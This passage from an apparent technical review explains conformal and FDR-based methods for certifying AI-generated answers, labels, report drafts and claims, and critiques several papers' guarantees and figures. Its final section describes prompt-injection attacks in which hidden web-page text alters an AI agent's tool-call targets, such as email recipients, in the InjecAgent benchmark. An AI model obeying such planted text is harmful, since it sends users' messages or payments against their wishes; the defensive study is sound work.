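That is true before any eliminations. If one batch claim and the n calibration claims include K false claims in total, then under exchangeability the batch claim is false with probability K/(n + 1), and when it is false, F + 1 equals K. The batch claim therefore adds K/(n + 1) × 1/K = 1/(n + 1) to the average when K is at least 1, and nothing when K is 0. Adding up all m batch claims gives at most m/(n + 1).

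Elimination does not raise the average either. Suppose 6 false batch claims and 12 false calibration claims are left, so the ratio is 6/13. The next false claim removed is equally likely to be any of the 18. With probability 1/3 it comes from the batch and the ratio falls to 5/13, and with probability 2/3 it comes from the calibration set and the ratio rises to 6/12. The average is still 6/13. Removing a true claim doesn't change the ratio, and the company cannot raise the average by choosing when to stop, because it doesn't know which way the ratio will move next.

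The theorem requires each batch claim to be exchangeable with the calibration claims even when the rest of the batch is known. A batch with ten X-rays of one patient breaks this condition if every calibration X-ray shows a different patient, because the ten drafts are likely to be right or wrong together. The proof also assumes that no scores tie, which adding a little random noise to the scores can ensure.

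### Results on questions and X-rays

Gui and colleagues first tested the method on two question-answering datasets, TriviaQA and CoQA. They used OPT-13B and LLaMA-2-13B-chat, both now long out of date, to answer the questions. An answer counted as correct if enough of its words appeared in the same order in the reference answer. For each question they generated 20 answers and used the first as the claim. They drew batches of 500 questions and averaged the results over 500 repetitions.

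On TriviaQA, the average false share stayed within the target at every level from 5% to 95%. The gate's power, which is the share of correct answers it accepts, depended heavily on the answering model. With a 5% target, power was about 50% for LLaMA but almost zero for OPT. About half of OPT's answers were wrong, compared with at most a quarter of LLaMA's.

The experiments also tested an uncalibrated rule, which accepted an answer if the model gave it at least a 1 − α probability of being right. This rule exceeded the target and accepted fewer correct answers than Conformal Alignment. For OPT, the two least useful inputs were the model's self-assessment and the number of different meanings among the 20 answers. The most useful inputs measured how many words the answers had in common. The ranking for LLaMA was similar.

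Gui and colleagues conclude that a few hundred labelled answers are enough. They found that more labels raised power slightly, mainly at strict targets, and made the results more stable. The formula shows why small samples give unstable results. The table uses their 30% calibration share, a batch of 500 and a 5% target.

| Labelled answers | Calibration claims | Smallest p-value | Fewest claims the gate can accept, if any |
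|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 30 | 1/31 | 323 |
| 500 | 150 | 1/151 | 67 |
| 2,000 | 600 | 1/601 | 17 |

With 100 labelled answers, the gate either accepts at least 323 of the 500 new answers or rejects them all. An average over many repetitions does not show this.

For the X-ray test, Gui and colleagues trained a small drafting model on 43,300 images from MIMIC-CXR, a public collection of chest X-rays with radiologists' reports. The FDR again stayed within the target, and 500 labelled reports were still enough for a useful gate. Power was lower than for question answering, which they attribute to the harder task and the drafting model's limited training. Word overlap among the ten drafts was again the most useful input. Measures that used a language model to judge whether two drafts contradicted each other did slightly worse.

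These results are weaker evidence of medical safety than the application suggests. The study used a program called CheXbert, not radiologists, to judge the drafts. CheXbert reduced each draft and each radiologist's report to 14 yes-or-no findings, and a draft counted as correct if at least 12 of them matched. In one example, the gate accepted a draft that left out the mild degenerative changes the radiologist had noted along the spine, and the draft counted as correct. Gui and colleagues acknowledge that CheXbert's scores can differ from human evaluation and suggest using human labels in future work.

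Automatic labels can also mark correct answers as wrong. One TriviaQA question asks for the club where Sally Bowles works in the film *Cabaret*. LLaMA answered "Kit Kat Klub", but the reference answer was "KitKat", so the word-matching rule marked the answer wrong. The answer's score was above the threshold, so the gate accepted it, and this counted as an error.

### Accepting AI labels for datasets

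People who build datasets face a similar choice when an AI model can label thousands of images or questions cheaply. *Provable Selective Auto-labeling with Reliability Guarantees* (Huang, Liao et al., 2025) proposes a method for this called Conformal Labeling. People label a random sample of the dataset, and the builder uses those labels to decide which AI labels to accept for the rest. Because both parts come from the same dataset, the exchangeability assumption is much easier to defend than it is for next month's X-rays.

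The method uses the AI model's own confidence as the score instead of training a predictor, as Conformal Alignment does, so all the human labels can go to calibration. To compute a p-value, it divides by the number of false calibration claims plus one, whereas Conformal Alignment divides by the number of all calibration claims plus one. If 80 of 1,000 calibration claims are false and 12 of those score at least as high as the new claim, the p-value is (12 + 1)/(80 + 1), or about 0.16.

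The ordinary Benjamini–Hochberg procedure would be very conservative with these larger p-values. In a batch of 500 with a 5% target, it could never accept a claim with a p-value of 16%. Huang and colleagues therefore multiply the target by (n + 1)/(n₀ + 1), where n₀ is the number of false calibration claims. In the example, this raises the level from 5% to 62%, and the claim passes if the procedure accepts at least 130 claims in total.

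That is the same number as under Conformal Alignment, because the n₀ + 1 in the p-value cancels the n₀ + 1 in the correction. Given the same scores and calibration claims, the two methods apply the same test, except that Conformal Labeling uses a random number to break ties, which makes its p-values slightly smaller.

In one of the paper's main comparisons, on ImageNet with a 10% target for the false discovery rate, Conformal Labeling accepted 79% of the correct labels from a ResNet-34 classifier, while the ordinary Benjamini–Hochberg procedure accepted 45%. But the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure used uncorrected p-values, which are larger. Conformal Alignment doesn't use these larger p-values, so the gain is not an improvement over Conformal Alignment's selection rule.

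The guarantee holds in the experiments. The next table also includes Geifman and El-Yaniv's algorithm, which bounds the false rate of the accepted set with high probability, here with δ = 20%. The target is 10% in the first three rows and 5% in the last two. Numbers in brackets are the average false share.

| Dataset and model | Base false rate | Accepted by the high-confidence rule | Accepted by Conformal Labeling |
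|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, DenseNet-161 | 22.9% | 66.1% (7.7%) | 72.8% (10.0%) |
| MedMCQA, Llama-3.1-8B | 40.4% | 8.5% (3.7%) | 21.1% (9.9%) |
| MMLU, Llama-3.1-70B | 18.2% | 73.1% (7.7%) | 80.1% (10.0%) |
| MATH-500, Qwen3-4B-Thinking | 5.2% | 42.9% (1.7%) | 94.9% (4.7%) |
| HumanEval+, Qwen3-4B-Thinking | 2.3% | 1.0% (0.6%) | 100% (2.4%) |

Huang and colleagues also tested whether the accepted labels help train a better model. On synthetic data with ten classes, they added examples with labels accepted at an FDR target of 10% to 2,000 correctly labelled examples. Accuracy rose from 64.9% to 69.6% for a nearest-neighbour classifier but only from 59.8% to 60.1% for XGBoost, a method based on decision trees. A 10% error rate among the added labels therefore did no net harm here, but the benefit varied a great deal between the two classifiers.

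### Why one rule accepted 100% and the other 1%

The last row of the table covers HumanEval+, a set of 164 programming problems, of which Huang and colleagues used 100 for calibration and 64 for testing. The model's programs were wrong on only about 2.3% of the problems, so accepting everything already met the 5% target. Conformal Labeling's win in this row is therefore less decisive than it looks.

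Conformal Labeling accepts the whole batch whenever (n₀ + 1)/(n + 1) is at most α, where n₀ is the number of errors among the n calibration problems. With 100 calibration problems and a 5% target, the condition holds if there are at most four errors. The model made about four errors across all 164 problems, so the calibration set could hardly contain more than four, and the gate accepted everything in every repetition, regardless of the scores.

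The 1% figure probably comes from how the high-confidence rule searches for a threshold. With 100 labels, Geifman and El-Yaniv's binary search takes seven steps and runs each test at δ/7. The first step tests the threshold that accepts the 50 highest-scoring claims. Even if all 50 are correct, the upper bound on the error rate is 6.9%, so the test fails. The search then moves to stricter thresholds, which accept fewer claims and cannot pass either. It ends at the strictest threshold, which accepts about one claim in a hundred and has no certificate.

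A simpler high-confidence rule would have done much better. If the builder decides in advance to test only whether to accept everything, the exact binomial test at δ = 20% passes with up to two errors among 100 labels. The 164 problems contain four errors, so about half of all random splits would pass, and the gate would then accept the whole batch. The other splits would fail because they put three or four errors among the 100 labels, too many to rule out a true error rate above 5% with that confidence.

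The stronger guarantee therefore reduces acceptance, but by less than the drop from 100% to 1% suggests. The ImageNet row shows the difference better, because with 1,000 calibration labels the search is much less of an obstacle.

Huang and colleagues show how far a single run can exceed the target under the weaker guarantee. They used Qwen3-32B to label MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test, in 1,000 runs with a 10% target for the false share. With 100 calibration labels, the false share exceeded 10% in 46% of runs, and in the worst tenth of runs it was at least 13.9%. With 1,000 calibration labels, it still exceeded 10% in 48% of runs, but in the worst tenth it was at least 11.4%. More calibration labels bring the false share closer to the target but don't make it more likely to stay below it.

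The difference between the guarantees matters most when the calibration set contains no errors. The score then cannot affect the p-values, because there are no false claims to compare with. Huang and colleagues examined this on HumanEval+ with a more accurate model and a 1% target. With 90 calibration problems and no errors among them, the gate accepted an average of 42% of the correct programs, chosen by random tie-breaking. With 100 problems, it accepted every program, and 1.56% of them were wrong.

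This doesn't violate the theorem, which averages over all calibration samples, including those that contain an error. But if a builder sees 100 correct labels, the exact binomial upper bound on the error rate at δ = 5% is about 3%, so the labels don't establish a 1% error rate.

### Batches with few acceptances, or none

The algorithms also control different rates. Huang and colleagues write that statisticians generally prefer the FDR to the accepted-set false rate, which the testing literature calls the marginal FDR. One reason, which goes back to Benjamini and Hochberg, is that if every claim in a batch is false, no rule that ever accepts a claim can control the accepted-set false rate, because that rate is always 100%. Such a rule can still keep the FDR at or below 5% by accepting nothing in at least 95% of such batches.

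That makes the FDR easier to guarantee, but it doesn't make the accepted claims more reliable. When Gui and colleagues trained the X-ray predictor on only one of its weaker inputs, the gate often accepted nothing at strict targets, and its FDR fell to zero. Someone who saw only the FDR might think this was the safest gate in the comparison.

Empty batches are irrelevant to a doctor who has just received a set of accepted reports. If the gate accepts something in a fraction q of batches, the average false share among those batches can be as high as α/q. With a 5% target, this limit is 5.6% if the gate accepts something in 90% of batches, but 25% if it does so in only 20%. A company that reports an FDR should therefore also report how often its gate accepts nothing.

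The two rates can differ even when every batch has acceptances, because the FDR gives each batch equal weight. Suppose a gate accepts 10 claims on Monday, 2 of them false, and 990 on Tuesday, 10 of them false. The average of the two daily false shares is 10.5%, but 1.2% of all accepted claims are false. The daily average is more useful if different people rely on each day's batch, and the overall share is more useful if one organisation bears the consequences of every error.

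The FDR guarantee also holds only on average, so if a company reuses one calibration set for many batches, an unlucky set can push the share of false acceptances above the target in all of them.

### When claims arrive one at a time

The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure needs the whole batch before it can accept any claim. A company that reruns it every time a new claim arrives may have to withdraw earlier acceptances.

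*Online Conformal Selection with Accept-to-Reject Changes* (Liu, Xi and colleagues, 2025) gives a small example with a 10% target for the false discovery rate. The first claim has a p-value of 0.1, just low enough to be accepted in a batch of one. The second has a p-value of 0.2. In a batch of two, the procedure accepts a claim only if the smaller p-value is at most 0.05 or both are at most 0.1. Neither condition holds, so the procedure accepts neither claim and withdraws its earlier acceptance of the first.

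Larger batches have the same problem. Suppose a gate has accepted exactly 130 of 500 claims at the 13/1,001 cutoff, and 100 more claims arrive, of which 20 score above the cutoff. Keeping that cutoff now requires 156 claims above it, but there are only 150, so the gate must tighten the cutoff and withdraw some acceptances. Withdrawing them may be harmless for labels in an unfinished dataset, but it's useless if the company has already paid the invoices or sent the reports to doctors.

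Liu and colleagues propose a procedure called OCS-ARC, in which acceptances are final but a declined claim can still be accepted later. The phrase "accept-to-reject" in its name can be misread as the opposite because it comes from hypothesis testing, where rejecting the hypothesis that a claim is false means accepting the claim.

OCS-ARC gives the j-th claim to arrive a fixed weight γⱼ, and the weights add up to at most 1. If the procedure accepts k claims, each of them must satisfy:

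- pⱼ ≤ kαγⱼ

The procedure uses the largest k for which at least k claims meet this condition. In the ordinary procedure, every claim has weight 1/m, which shrinks as the batch grows. In OCS-ARC, a claim's weight never changes and new arrivals can only increase k, so a claim that has passed continues to pass. Liu and colleagues prove that the FDR is at most α at every step. The guarantee requires the stream to meet an exchangeability condition like the one for batches, so it fails if the stream drifts.

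They tested it on TriviaQA with LLaMA-2-13B-chat, using 400 labelled answers to train the predictor, 400 for calibration, and a stream of 200 new answers. At each of four checkpoints, the average false share over 100 repetitions was below every target they tried. In a recruitment dataset with a 20% target, the procedure found about 80% of the suitable candidates after 200 arrivals, while a simpler rule that used the same weights but tested each candidate separately found about 10%.

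The drawback is that the fixed weights have to shrink. In the main experiments, they start at 0.01 and fall by 1% with each claim. With a 5% target, a claim with a p-value of 1/1,001 needs two acceptances if it arrives first and 302 if it arrives 500th. In an ordinary batch of 500, it would need ten. The thousandth claim would need more than 45,000, so with these weights the procedure would in effect stop accepting new claims. The random tie-breaking that Liu and colleagues use can lower the smallest p-values, but it doesn't remove this limit. If the weights shrink more slowly, the procedure can accept claims for longer, but it is stricter at the start. The longest test stream had 600 claims, so the experiments don't show how well the procedure would work in a gate that runs for years.

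### Using reviewers' answers during selection

Reviewers produce new labels when they check claims that the gate declined. A company would like to use these labels to improve the checker, but changing the scores after looking at the data normally invalidates the guarantee. In *ACS*, Gui and colleagues show that the company can improve the checker and keep the guarantee if it hides the right information.

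The method follows the process of elimination from the proof. It mixes the calibration claims with the batch, removes the least promising claim, and can then rank the remaining claims again. The new ranking may use all the true calibration claims and everything about the removed claims, including any labels from reviewers. It must not use information about which of the other remaining claims belong to the batch and which are false calibration claims. Under this restriction, the next false claim removed is still equally likely to come from any position among the remaining false claims, and the proof works as before.

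The method would first eliminate the drafts that looked worst and send them to the hospital's radiologists. The hospital could then retrain the predictor on their corrections and use it to rerank the remaining drafts before the next eliminations. Gui and colleagues report that adding labels in this way increased power in simulations and in tests with language models. But the hospital would have to wait for the radiologists, because the method accepts no drafts until the elimination stops.

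The same freedom lets an analyst change the ranking criterion partway through. A chemist choosing drug candidates could first favour the most promising compounds and later favour those that differ from the rest. The FDR guarantee would still hold, but only for the final set. If the chemist looked at the hidden labels and then started again with a better ranking, the proof would no longer apply.

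## Claims inside one long answer

A biography or medical explanation written by a chatbot may contain twenty claims, and one false claim can mislead the reader even if the other nineteen are right. Limiting the error rate of individual claims may therefore protect the reader too little. *Language Models with Conformal Factuality Guarantees* (Mohri and Hashimoto, 2024) proposed a guarantee for the whole answer, called conformal factuality. A language model splits the answer into short claims, a checker scores each one, and a gate accepts the claims that score high enough, which stay in the text, and removes the rest. The probability that the remaining text contains any false claim is then at most α.

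### One number for each answer

Suppose a chatbot writes a short biography of an architect, and people check its five claims.

| Claim | Score | Label |
|---|---|---|
| She was an American architect | 0.97 | True |
| She worked mainly in California | 0.91 | True |
| She designed the county courthouse | 0.84 | False |
| She was born in 1926 | 0.72 | True |
| She won a national medal | 0.55 | False |

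Calibration reduces this answer to one number, 0.84, the highest score of any false claim. A threshold above 0.84 removes every false claim, while a lower one accepts the claim about the courthouse. The claim about the medal doesn't affect the number, because any threshold that removes the courthouse claim also removes the medal claim. An answer with no false claims gets the lowest possible number, because the gate can safely accept all of it.

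With 99 labelled answers and a 10% target, the company sorts the 99 numbers and takes the 90th smallest. In general, with n answers and a target of α, it takes the number in position (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up. If that number is 0.88, the gate keeps claims that score above 0.88. It would keep the first two claims in the biography and remove the other three, including the correct year of birth.

The proof is the usual ranking argument, applied to whole answers. The new answer's number has a 10% chance of ranking above the 90th smallest calibration number, and a false claim can be accepted only when it does. The claims within an answer can depend on each other in any way, because each answer counts as a single observation.

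After the gate removes claims, the language model turns the rest back into prose. The guarantee holds for the new text only if this rewriting neither adds nor drops anything, which is hard to ensure. In one of Mohri and Hashimoto's examples, a biography of a para-athlete, the gate removed the claim that he had had polio, but the rewritten text still says he pursued his passion "despite his condition".

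### Why 2,000 claims are not 2,000 observations

Claims from the same answer are far from statistically independent. The prompt that splits the answers uses the word "independent" to mean that each claim makes sense on its own. A chatbot that confuses two people with the same name will probably get the birthplace, the career and the prizes wrong together. Splitting also produces near-duplicates. One answer about reactive arthritis yielded separate claims that the condition is typically temporary, that it resolves on its own, and that it resolves on its own once the infection is treated.

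Suppose a company labels 200 answers of ten claims each and wants at most 2% of all claims to be both accepted and false. Let F be the number of accepted false claims in the labeled data. If the company treats each answer as one unit, conformal risk control must allow for the next answer adding ten accepted false claims. The condition is therefore (F + 10)/(2,000 + 10) ≤ 2%, which permits F to be at most 30. If the company instead treats the data as 2,000 separate claims, the formula allows for only one more accepted false claim. The condition becomes (F + 1)/(2,000 + 1) ≤ 2%, which permits up to 39.

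Treating claims from the same answer as independent is a worse mistake for a high-probability guarantee. If a threshold fixed in advance accepts all 2,000 claims and 20 of them are false, the exact binomial bound at δ = 5% is 1.45%. But if the 20 errors come from two answers that are entirely wrong, the company has seen 2 failed answers out of 200, and the bound is 3.1%. Most data lie between these cases. With a correlation of 0.3 between errors in the same answer, the 2,000 claims carry about as much information as 540 independent ones.

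The exact error rate for claims only loosely limits the share of answers that contain an error. If 2% of accepted claims are false and every answer contains ten accepted claims, the share of answers with at least one false claim could be as low as 2%, if all ten claims are false in each flawed answer, or as high as 20%, if no answer has more than one false claim. With independent errors it would be about 18%. A company that wants to limit flawed answers therefore has to count flawed answers during calibration.

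### Flawed answers and false claims

Suppose the gate filters 100 answers. It removes every claim from 40 of them, leaves four true claims in each of 50, and leaves three true claims and one false claim in each of the other 10. The error rate ranges from 2.5% to 16.7%, depending on how it is defined.

| Error rate | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Answers that contain a false claim | 10/100 | 10% |
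| Non-empty answers that contain a false claim | 10/60 | 16.7% |
| Accepted claims that are false | 10/240 | 4.2% |
| Average false share per answer, counting empty answers as zero | (10 × 25%)/100 | 2.5% |

Conformal factuality limits the first rate but not the second, because an empty answer counts as a success, as it does in the joint false-accept rate. The second rate is the one that matters to people who receive some text.

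It doesn't limit the accepted-set false rate to α either. If all four claims in each of the ten flawed answers were false, the share of flawed answers would still be 10%, but 40 of the 240 accepted claims, or 16.7%, would be false. A patient who acts on a whole medical answer needs a limit on flawed answers, while the accepted-set rate is more useful to someone who stores the claims separately in a database.

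Mohri and Hashimoto also offer a compromise, which guarantees with probability 1 − α that at least a chosen fraction of the remaining claims is true. The fraction that is true can rise or fall as the threshold rises, so each calibration answer's number becomes the lowest threshold at and above which the answer always meets the requirement. They required 70% for biographies, 90% for general questions and 80% for mathematics. This saved some claims, but they describe the gains as small.

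### How much text survived

Mohri and Hashimoto tested the method on GPT-4, using 50 prompts from each of three datasets: biographies, questions people typed into Google, and mathematics problems. They checked the claims themselves because they had found extensive errors in labels from crowd workers. They counted subjective claims as correct and unverifiable claims as false.

A frequency score worked best. GPT-4 wrote five more answers to the same prompt, and the score counted how many of them supported each claim. About a quarter of the original biographies were free of false claims. Filtering raised this to about 80% but removed roughly half of the claims. For the Google questions, filtering raised the share of error-free answers by about 15 percentage points, from roughly 75%, and removed a quarter of the claims. For mathematics, the gain was similar, and filtering removed only about 10%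 of the claims.

These averages include answers that lost all or nearly all of their claims. The gate cut a paragraph about Zelma Wilson down to the statement that she was an American architect. It removed every claim from a biography of a Colombian high jumper, and the reader got a suggestion to use a search engine instead.

To check the guarantee, they split each set of 50 answers into 25 for calibration and 25 for testing, 1,000 times. On average, the share of error-free answers closely matched the target, but the share varied between splits with a standard deviation of about 9 percentage points, roughly what chance would produce with samples this small. With 25 labelled answers and a 10% target, the threshold is the second-highest of the 25 numbers, so a single unusual answer can change it a lot.

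### Weak scores and two remedies

A false claim with a high score raises the number for its whole answer. If this happens in more than about 10% of answers, a 10% target forces the threshold above those scores. Cherian, Gibbs and Candès (2024), in *Large language model validity via enhanced conformal prediction methods*, found that the available scores were only weakly related to whether claims were true, so enforcing a strict guarantee removed much of the text.

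They tested this on several thousand medical questions answered by GPT-3.5-Turbo. With the frequency score and a 10% target, the gate kept only 24% of the claims on average. One question asked how often a shingles vaccine is required. GPT-3.5-Turbo's answer covered the recommended age, the number of doses and the interval between them, and a 90% guarantee required removing nearly all of it.

Their first remedy, conditional boosting, trains a better score by combining four existing ones: the frequency score, the claim's position in the answer, and two confidence estimates from a language model. The procedure repeatedly splits the training answers in two, calibrates a threshold on one part, and counts how many claims that threshold keeps in the other. It then adjusts the weights of the four scores to keep more claims. This adjustment requires calculating how the threshold changes with the weights,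 and one of the paper's main technical contributions is a proof that it changes smoothly enough to do so. A separate set of labelled answers then supplies the final threshold. The new score raised retention from 24% to 39% at the same 10% target.

The second remedy replaces the 90% guarantee for every answer with a separate stated probability that each answer contains no false claim, set low enough for the gate to keep most of the text. Cherian and colleagues first take a set of labelled answers and find, for each one, the strictest guarantee that still keeps at least 70% of its claims. They then train a model to predict that level from features such as the prompt's length and the average frequency score. Last, they calibrate the thresholds on fresh labelled answers, so that answers with a stated probability of, for example, 70% to 75% are free of false claims about that often.

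The stated probabilities in the medical test ranged from 50% to 85% and matched the observed frequencies well. Most answers kept at least 70% of their claims. The shingles answer kept almost all of its claims, with a stated probability of 63%.

That figure means a 37% chance that the vaccine advice contains a false claim. A reader can rely on it when deciding whether to check further, but it would be a poor basis for publishing the answer without review. If a company showed every filtered answer regardless of its stated probability, the share of answers with a false claim would be the average of the individual risks, between 15% and 50%. Boosting is therefore the more useful remedy for automatic acceptance, because it keeps more text without weakening the guarantee.

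Cherian and colleagues relaxed the requirement further for 8,516 biographies, counting an answer as acceptable if it kept at most three false claims. They wanted useful guarantees even for obscure people. The biographies average about 27 claims before filtering, so three false claims would be 11% of a typical biography, and a larger share of what remains after filtering.

The labels are also less reliable than in the original study, because hand-checking so many claims would have been too expensive. For the medical questions, GPT-3.5-Turbo judged whether a reference answer supported each claim, and another language model had written many of the reference answers. A true claim that the reference answer left out could count as false. In both tests, "free of false claims" therefore means that the labelling model rejected none of the claims.

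### Multiplying the scores

By February 2026, a method called MACI kept more text without lowering the guarantee. Noh, Lee and colleagues (2026) present it in *Multi-LLM Adaptive Conformal Inference for Reliable LLM Responses*, where they object to judging a whole answer by its single highest-scoring false claim. MACI sorts the claims from most to least likely, multiplies their scores in that order, and stops before the product falls below a threshold.

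For the architect, the running products are 0.97, 0.88, 0.74, 0.53 and 0.29. The product is 0.74 at the first false claim, so 0.74 is this answer's calibration number, apart from a small random adjustment at the boundary. A threshold of 0.80 would keep the first two claims.

Because the product rule multiplies the claims' scores, its result depends on how many claims the answer contains. Suppose an answer has twenty claims that each score 0.97. A gate that keeps every claim above 0.88 would keep all twenty, although the chance that all are true would be only 54% if the scores were accurate and the errors independent. The product rule with a threshold of 0.80 would keep seven. If an answer had only one claim, with a score of 0.85, the product rule would keep it and the simpler gate would remove it.

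Errors in the same answer are not independent, so the product usually differs from the true probability that every kept claim is right. However, calibration uses the product only for ranking. Noh and colleagues assume independence only when they calculate how much text an ideal filter could keep.

MACI limits the same risk as conformal factuality, the probability that an answer keeps any false claim, and does so separately within chosen groups of answers. It scores each claim with a weighted average of three language models' estimates of how likely the claim is to be true. The next table shows the results with a 90% target, averaged over 30 trials. The first figure in each cell is the share of answers with no false claim, and the second is the share of claims kept. Noh and colleagues used 2,000 answers per dataset, with 1,500 for fitting and calibration and 500 for testing. They ran Cherian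 and colleagues' method at a fixed level.

| Dataset | Mohri and Hashimoto | Cherian and colleagues | Noh and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical questions | 90%, 2% | 90%, 31% | 90%, 50% |
| Biographies | 90%, 1% | 89%, 11% | 90%, 25% |
| Expert questions | 91%, 13% | 85%, 17% | 90%, 15% |

With a 95% target, MACI kept 30% of the medical claims and 13% of the biography claims. On the biographies, Noh and colleagues also tested Cherian and colleagues' adaptive levels, set to keep about as much text as MACI. The adaptive version kept 26% of the claims and left 72% of answers free of false claims, while MACI kept 28% and left 90% free of them.

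The size of the improvement over the original method is doubtful. In the table, conformal factuality keeps 2% of the medical claims, but Cherian and colleagues reported 24% for the frequency score at the same target, and Noh and colleagues drew their answers from the same data. Details such as how the frequency score is computed must strongly affect how many claims are kept. MACI also used better scores than the other two methods, but it still kept the most text when all three used the frequency score, which suggests that the product rule itself helps.

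The expert questions are the hardest test and have the most trustworthy labels, because specialists judged the claims. On them, MACI kept 15% of the claims, hardly more than the original method's 13%. The reported share of claims MACI kept in each of three subject areas is 21% or 22%, which is hard to reconcile with 15% overall. The original method left about 91% of answers free of false claims whether the target was 80%, 90% or 95%, probably because many claims tied for the highest score and no threshold could separate them.

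The description of MACI is also inconsistent. In the main text, MACI multiplies the probabilities that claims are true, starting with the claim most likely to be true. According to the appendix, the code instead multiplies the probabilities that claims are false, starting with the claim least likely to be true. Calibration can give either rule a valid guarantee, but the argument about the ideal filter applies only to the first.

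### A 10% target and a 17% bound

*IntroConformal* (Atabuzzaman, Alexander and Thomas, September 2026) applies claim filtering to models that describe images. Its best-performing score comes from the model that wrote the description. The method shows that model the image again, asks whether a claim is true, and compares the probabilities the model assigns to "Yes" and "No".

In one example, a model described a photograph of three baseball players. Four true claims scored between 0.947 and 0.972, while the false claim that each player held a bat scored 0.619. The threshold was 0.940, so the gate removed the false claim and kept the true ones. For a picture of a pizza, the same threshold removed two false claims but also a true one, that there was a wine glass, which scored 0.927.

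Unlike conformal factuality and MACI, IntroConformal controls the share of an answer's remaining claims that are false, averaged over answers, with an empty answer counted as zero. This is the last of the four rates in the example of 100 filtered answers, where it was 2.5% although 10% of the answers contained a false claim. Calibration treats each answer as one observation, so dependence between claims in the same answer does not invalidate the guarantee.

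The method sets its threshold with Learn then Test and Hoeffding's inequality, using 400 calibration answers and δ = 10%. For a single threshold fixed in advance, the margin is √(ln(10)/800), or 5.4 percentage points. It passes a 10% target if the observed average is at most 4.6%.

But the procedure searches up to 20,000 thresholds, one for each claim score in the calibration data. A Bonferroni correction for that many tests raises the margin to √(ln(200,000)/800), or 12.4 points. Atabuzzaman and colleagues keep the uncorrected test at 10% and add the difference between the two margins to the stated bound:

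- 10% + (12.4% − 5.4%) = 17%

The procedure therefore guarantees, with probability at least 90%, that the average false share per answer is at most 17%. The 10% is only the level at which it tests each threshold.

An algorithm in the paper's appendix instead lowers the test level so that the user's original target holds. With these numbers, the test level would be 3%, less than the 5.4-point margin, so the algorithm could never accept a threshold, even with an observed error of zero. Certifying 10% with an observed average of 4.6% and 20,000 thresholds would take about 2,100 labelled answers.

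Most of this penalty is avoidable. Limiting the search to 100 thresholds chosen in advance would reduce the bound from 17% to about 14%, and fixed-sequence testing would keep it at 10%. The sequence can safely start at a very strict threshold here, because that threshold empties nearly every answer and empty answers count as zero. Choosing the thresholds in advance would also remove a gap in the current argument, which applies the correction to thresholds taken from the calibration data.

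The measured errors were well below the bound. The next table compares IntroConformal with an earlier filter on everyday photographs, with 100 test images per model. The earlier filter scores claims using CLIP, a separate model that matches text to images.

| Model | Average false share, IntroConformal | Answers emptied, IntroConformal | Answers emptied, CLIP filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5 | 5.4% | 25% | 57% |
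| Phi-3.5-Vision | 6.5% | 23% | 65% |
| Llama-3.2-Vision | 3.7% | 13% | 51% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 4.5% | 0% | 42% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 3.6% | 0% | 30% |

Empty answers lower the average false share, so the 17% bound does not imply that at least 83% of the remaining claims are true, although Atabuzzaman and colleagues write that it does. For LLaVA-1.5, the average was 5.4% and 75% of answers kept some text, so the false share among those answers was 5.4%/75%, or 7.2%. For the CLIP filter, whose average was 10.2%, the same calculation gives about 24%. On a test of detailed captions, IntroConformal emptied 78% of LLaVA-1.5's answers. Its measured error there was very low, but with that many empty answers, a 17% average would allow the false share in the remaining answers to average as much as 77%.

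The filter also removed many true claims. For LLaVA-1.5 on everyday photographs, it removed 97% of the false claims, but 59% of the claims it removed were true. For Qwen3-VL-8B, which made fewer mistakes, 88% of the removed claims were true. Atabuzzaman and colleagues don't report the share of claims kept, so these results can't be compared directly with MACI's retention figures.

Random labelling errors make the filter stricter. Flipping 5% of LLaVA-1.5's calibration labels at random raised the share of emptied answers from 25% to 54%, because some high-scoring true claims were now labelled false. Consistent labelling errors could instead make the threshold too lenient. Labels can easily differ on similar claims, as in the two example images, where the claim that the baseball scene captures "camaraderie and teamwork" counted as false but the claim that the pizza scene has a cozy and inviting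 atmosphere counted as true.

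## Document fields and error rates that differ between groups

An average error rate can hide a few answers that contain most of the errors. In business documents, it can also hide a high error rate for a whole kind of field, because software reads some fields much more reliably than others. A misread date may do little harm, but a misread account number can send money to the wrong person. If a gate uses one threshold to approve every kind of field, its certificate covers only the average error rate across all fields.

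In this example, a gate accepted 1,000 fields, and people then checked them all.

| Field | Accepted | False | Accepted-set false rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dates | 900 | 9 | 1% |
| Account numbers | 100 | 11 | 11% |
| All fields | 1,000 | 20 | 2% |

For a threshold fixed in advance, the exact binomial bound at δ = 5% is about 2.9% for all fields together, so the company could certify a 3% target. The certificate would be correct even though one in nine accepted account numbers was wrong. The bound for account numbers alone is about 17.5%.

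### What an overall limit says about one group

If a group makes up a share p of the fields and the overall error rate is at most α, the group's error rate can be as high as α/p, because all the errors may fall in that group. Account numbers are 10% of the accepted fields, so a 2% overall limit allows up to 20% of them to be wrong. A company that can control only the overall rate has to limit it to 0.2% (2% × 10%) to keep the error rate among account numbers at or below 2%.

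Rahman, Rahman and colleagues (2026) prove in *Beyond Aggregate Risk* that no looser overall target is enough. They study AI agents that use tools such as an email program, and group the arguments of each tool call by role. The claim to check is that nobody has tampered with an argument. An attacker may hide text on a web page to change an argument against the user's wishes, which is most dangerous for "target" arguments, such as the recipient of an email or the account for a payment.

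The proof compares two situations with the same scores and the same number of errors in each tool call. In one, every error is in the text of a message, and in the other, every error is in a target. A gate that uses only scores and error totals can't tell these situations apart, so it always has to be strict enough for the second.

The problem also appears in their tests on InjecAgent, a benchmark of such attacks. A gate with a 10% limit on the overall error rate had a rate of 2.9%, but it let through every target that an attacker had changed. These are joint rates, but the same arithmetic applies to accepted-set rates if p is the group's share of the accepted fields.

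### A separate threshold for each group

The usual remedy is Mondrian calibration, which means calibrating each group separately, using only that group's labels. The company can set each group's threshold with any of the earlier rules, provided it defines the groups before looking at the calibration labels and the gate can assign each new claim to its group.

The main drawback of certifying each group separately is that it requires more labels. Certifying a 2% accepted-set rate at δ = 5% takes at least 149 accepted claims, all error-free. This minimum applies to each group, so ten field types need at least 1,490 labels. If the company wants all ten certificates to hold together with 95% confidence, it can test each at δ = 0.5%, which raises the minimum to 263 labels per type, or 2,630 in total.

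To certify account numbers through an overall error rate of 0.2%, the company would need at least 1,497 accepted fields with no errors. A random sample of that size contains about 150 account numbers, so separate calibration saves few labels if the company samples at random, but many if it deliberately labels more account numbers. Separate calibration can also still work despite errors in the dates, whose 1% error rate would rule out an overall rate of 0.2%.

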